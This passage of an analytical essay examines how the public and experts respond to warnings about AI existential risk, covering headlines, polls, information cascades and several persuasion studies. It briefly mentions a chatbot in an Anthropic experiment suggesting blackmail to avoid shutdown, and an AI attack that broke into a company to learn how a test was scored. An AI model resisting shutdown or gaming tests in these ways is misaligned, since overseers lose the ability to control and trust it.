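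Several of these replies fit more than one category. Critics who share a suspicion can also want opposite policies. Karpf and The American Conservative both think Amodei's plan would give his company too much power, but Karpf wants the government to restrain the industry, while The American Conservative fears that such restraints would crush small firms.

### The same essay under different headlines

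*Same Song, New Ticker* claims that every outlet ran the same headline about the second essay, that Anthropic was delaying its next model. The television stations KTVU and WPXI did lead with the delay, but Scripps News led with the pause in releasing models. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, began with the 14-day wait and quickly added that Amodei was recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. Lotz's headline for Axios included both the delay and the call for legislation.

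Each headline was accurate, but depending on which one they saw, people who read no further could have thought Anthropic had given up new releases for two weeks, six weeks or an unlimited period. WPXI's headline also said the delay was "over safety concerns", which might suggest that something had gone wrong. Amodei had specifically denied that, and The Straits Times quoted his denial.

Freedom Bunker's repost of an article from the financial blog ZeroHedge put Le Pogam's criticisms and his "Skynet" joke above its account of the essay, so readers would have seen the case against Amodei's plan before most of its details. Further down, the article listed the models Anthropic had released since September.

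The Associated Press, in a report that ABC11 carried on 14 September, treated the first essay as the latest episode in a debate going back to Alan Turing. On how reasonable the fears were, it wrote, "No one knows." This was fair to a reader new to the subject, although the report switched between AI escaping control and criminals using AI to make a disease. Coverage like this may be one reason why people who tell pollsters they fear AI often mean its misuse.

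In China, the state-run Global Times presented the same essay as a trade dispute, in which the threat came from America rather than from AI. It called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reported.

### Why posts and polls disagree

In Politico's September poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but existential risk was a tiny part of what people watched on TikTok and YouTube. Both results could be right even if nothing changed between June and September, because the pollster raised the subject, while people who make videos choose their own. Posts therefore come closer to measuring salience, which is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues. Few voters name AI when pollsters ask an open question. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing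 specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The people who post about AI aren't typical either. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as a place where researchers and executives argue about AI in real time, but says AI enthusiasts are a tiny share of its users. People who are cynical about the industry's motives may be similarly over-represented. Only 26 per cent in the Politico poll said AI leaders' warnings of existential risk were a marketing stunt, so Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the doubters a "loud minority". He went too far in adding that the public was largely "buying" what the leaders said. Only about a quarter of Americans have even some trust in these leaders,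 so many people may fear AI for reasons of their own.

Platforms also spread some warnings much further than others. Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar post in 2024 and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that anger about data centres had made the audience more receptive. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

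In an information cascade, a related process, people copy the decisions they see others make. If two researchers endorse a warning and eight colleagues with no opinion then follow them, the ten endorsements reflect only two independent judgements. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic had inside knowledge, so their support was stronger evidence than a copied endorsement. But a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and Lichtenberg is right that Coxon's reach doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

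The view count also doesn't show how many people saw the post, because many people probably saw it several times. If every view had come from a different person, the post would have reached the equivalent of four-fifths of X's daily mobile users, who numbered about 125 million in January 2026, according to Axios.

Money and presentation also affect how many people see the warnings. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down.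 The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and it went on to get 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Journalists then pick up posts that are already spreading. Two Anthropic employees, Coxon and Evan Hubinger, set off what Axios called a ferocious news cycle, Coxon with a thread and Hubinger with a post estimating the risk. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of extinction suits the media because it is dramatic and because many people think pessimists are cleverer than optimists. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, pollsters were asking Americans about AI destroying humanity. Their samples included people who never post on social media, but those people had been reading the same news.

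## Whether hearing the warnings changes minds

Pollsters usually question different people each time, so a rise in concern after a week of alarming news doesn't show who changed their mind or why. A few researchers have instead asked the same people before and after they heard a warning, or given randomly chosen groups different things to read.

### An hour at a Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

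*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the results of an anonymous survey that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both before and after the event. Respondents answered a version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment that told them to assume companies would carry on largely unimpeded, and they rated their confidence in their answer. They also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

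The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The median appears to have risen much further, from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven ranges and the median is the midpoint of one of them. No value between 50 and 70 was possible, so a few people moving up from the middle range may have been enough to cause the whole increase.

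People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more.

| Heard the arguments before? | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The experts who became less worried numbered only two, too few to show that expertise makes an audience harder to persuade.

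After Soares's talk, agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, because almost everyone already agreed. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend an evening talk with that title are probably readier than most to take its warning seriously, so the result is a poor guide to how a reluctant audience would react.

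There was also no control group. Chance is very unlikely to explain why 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them, but the arguments may not have been the cause. Some people might have raised their estimates just from thinking about the question for an hour, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that others may have felt social pressure to do so. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who took that survey was about 4 points instead of 6. An organiser could solve much of this by randomly assigning half of those who sign up to a second evening and surveying both halves after the first evening.

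### Frightening articles and human-sounding machines

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested written material on people they recruited online in the United States between January and May 2026. They analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and purchases.

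Some versions described the software in human terms, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". Others made the same point by referring to the mechanisms behind the models. Critics such as Emily Bender object to human terms because they can mislead people about what the software is. "Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, suggests that the chatbot perceives things.

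The wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 opinions that Hou and colleagues measured, including whether people might lose control of AI. The result for the 13th was inconclusive, as was the result on losing control when they looked only at the texts about language models. A study done in a single sitting can't rule out a gradual effect from years of reading about machines that think.

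Another 97 people read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. A real change predicted the answers about AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change did, and the answers about safety testing 37 times better.

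The result on losing control, however, was inconclusive. With only 97 readers, the study could have missed a modest effect. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues also used different statements about losing control before and after the reading, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If people found the second set harder to agree with, that could have hidden a real increase in worry. The finding about safety testing has the same weakness, so the finding about AI's effect on society is the most reliable.

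Researchers can change a warning's wording more easily than they can isolate the effect of who gives it. Field randomly gave AI experts one of four passages. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. The three warnings made different arguments in different styles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an author's reputation from the effect of what he wrote.

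### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

If alarming articles can change opinions, they might also draw attention away from the harm AI does now, as Timnit Gebru and others fear. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The participants were American, except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

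Participants saw five headlines, each with an opening passage, about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. They raised average ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 people raising their rating by one point while the rest keep theirs the same.

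To test the distraction argument, Hoes and Gilardi examined how the same headlines affected opinions about present harms. They measured each opinion in the first or second experiment and again in the third.

| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
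| They would have a significant impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories crowded out present harms, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it didn't reappear in the third experiment. That experiment is the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42 just missed the threshold, so it is only weak evidence for that argument.

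Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of both about equally significant. Anyone thinking of literal extinction should have rated its impact far above that of biased software, so some participants may not have had extinction in mind when they answered.

These experiments count strongly against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs. But the distraction argument is also about institutions, and showing people headlines in an online survey can't test the claims about investment, executives and lawmakers that Swoboda and colleagues examined. A participant can give both dangers a high score, but a foundation with $10 million to give away, or a committee with time for six hearings, has to choose between them. Comparing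 grants and hearing agendas before and after a wave of warnings would be a better test of the institutional claim.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposite views argue about AI for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, a follow-up to the institute's tournament on threats to humanity. Eleven participants, mostly safety researchers and people who knew the field well, were worried about AI. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

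The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. This kind of exercise is called an adversarial collaboration.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each median moved by a fifth of its original value, but the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The sceptics' rise appears only in the median, as their mean estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent.

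The other side's arguments may not have caused the larger shift either. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to react. One participant went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because the public mood had shifted and most of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement, apparently the one-sentence statement of 30 May. These participants became less worried because others seemed to be taking the warnings seriously, so a fall in concern can be a sign that warnings are working.

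### What the two sides disagreed about

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise most of the other's arguments well. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's argument that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The sceptics made nearly the opposite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

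The choice between these two starting points can greatly change the estimated chance of extinction. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of going wrong. The chance of extinction is about 3 per cent if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, but about 97 per cent if all five must go right for humanity to survive.

The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields by 2100 at 90 per cent, and the worried group put it at 88 per cent. The sceptics also saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the worried group. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main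 force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for many large mammals. This group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

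Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was METR or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Both sides expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between their estimates. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1 per cent can't expect more than a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1 per cent.

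The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The Hugging Face attack was a partial demonstration, although breaking into a company to learn how a test is scored is different from copying oneself to avoid shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would be one of the best ways to find out whether the events of summer 2026 changed informed people's minds.

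Another commenter on the institute's summary thought an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with a record of good predictions. That inference is reasonable but limited, because their record is mostly on short-term questions. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, which makes them harder to persuade than the newcomers at Harvard.

### From belief to action

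The Harvard survey and both sets of reading experiments measured opinions in a single sitting, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. YouGov's figures for fear of extinction fell between 2023 and 2025, which would fit a fading effect, but much else happened in that time.

These studies also didn't show that anyone had moved AI up their list of concerns. The Harvard audience agreed more strongly that preventing extinction should be a global priority, but didn't have to say what should rank lower as a result. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in their first experiment whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is at least a small action. In their published article, however, they judge the distraction argument only by the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

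People may also be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. One of the institute's sceptics called a 1 per cent risk high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. For people like these, an argument about whether a safety measure would work could matter more than another about the odds.

When Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would change participants' estimates of the risk from AI, one of the most informative for both sceptical and worried participants was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. If so, a warning may persuade sceptics more when it comes from a fellow sceptic who has changed their mind than from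 someone who has been worried for years.
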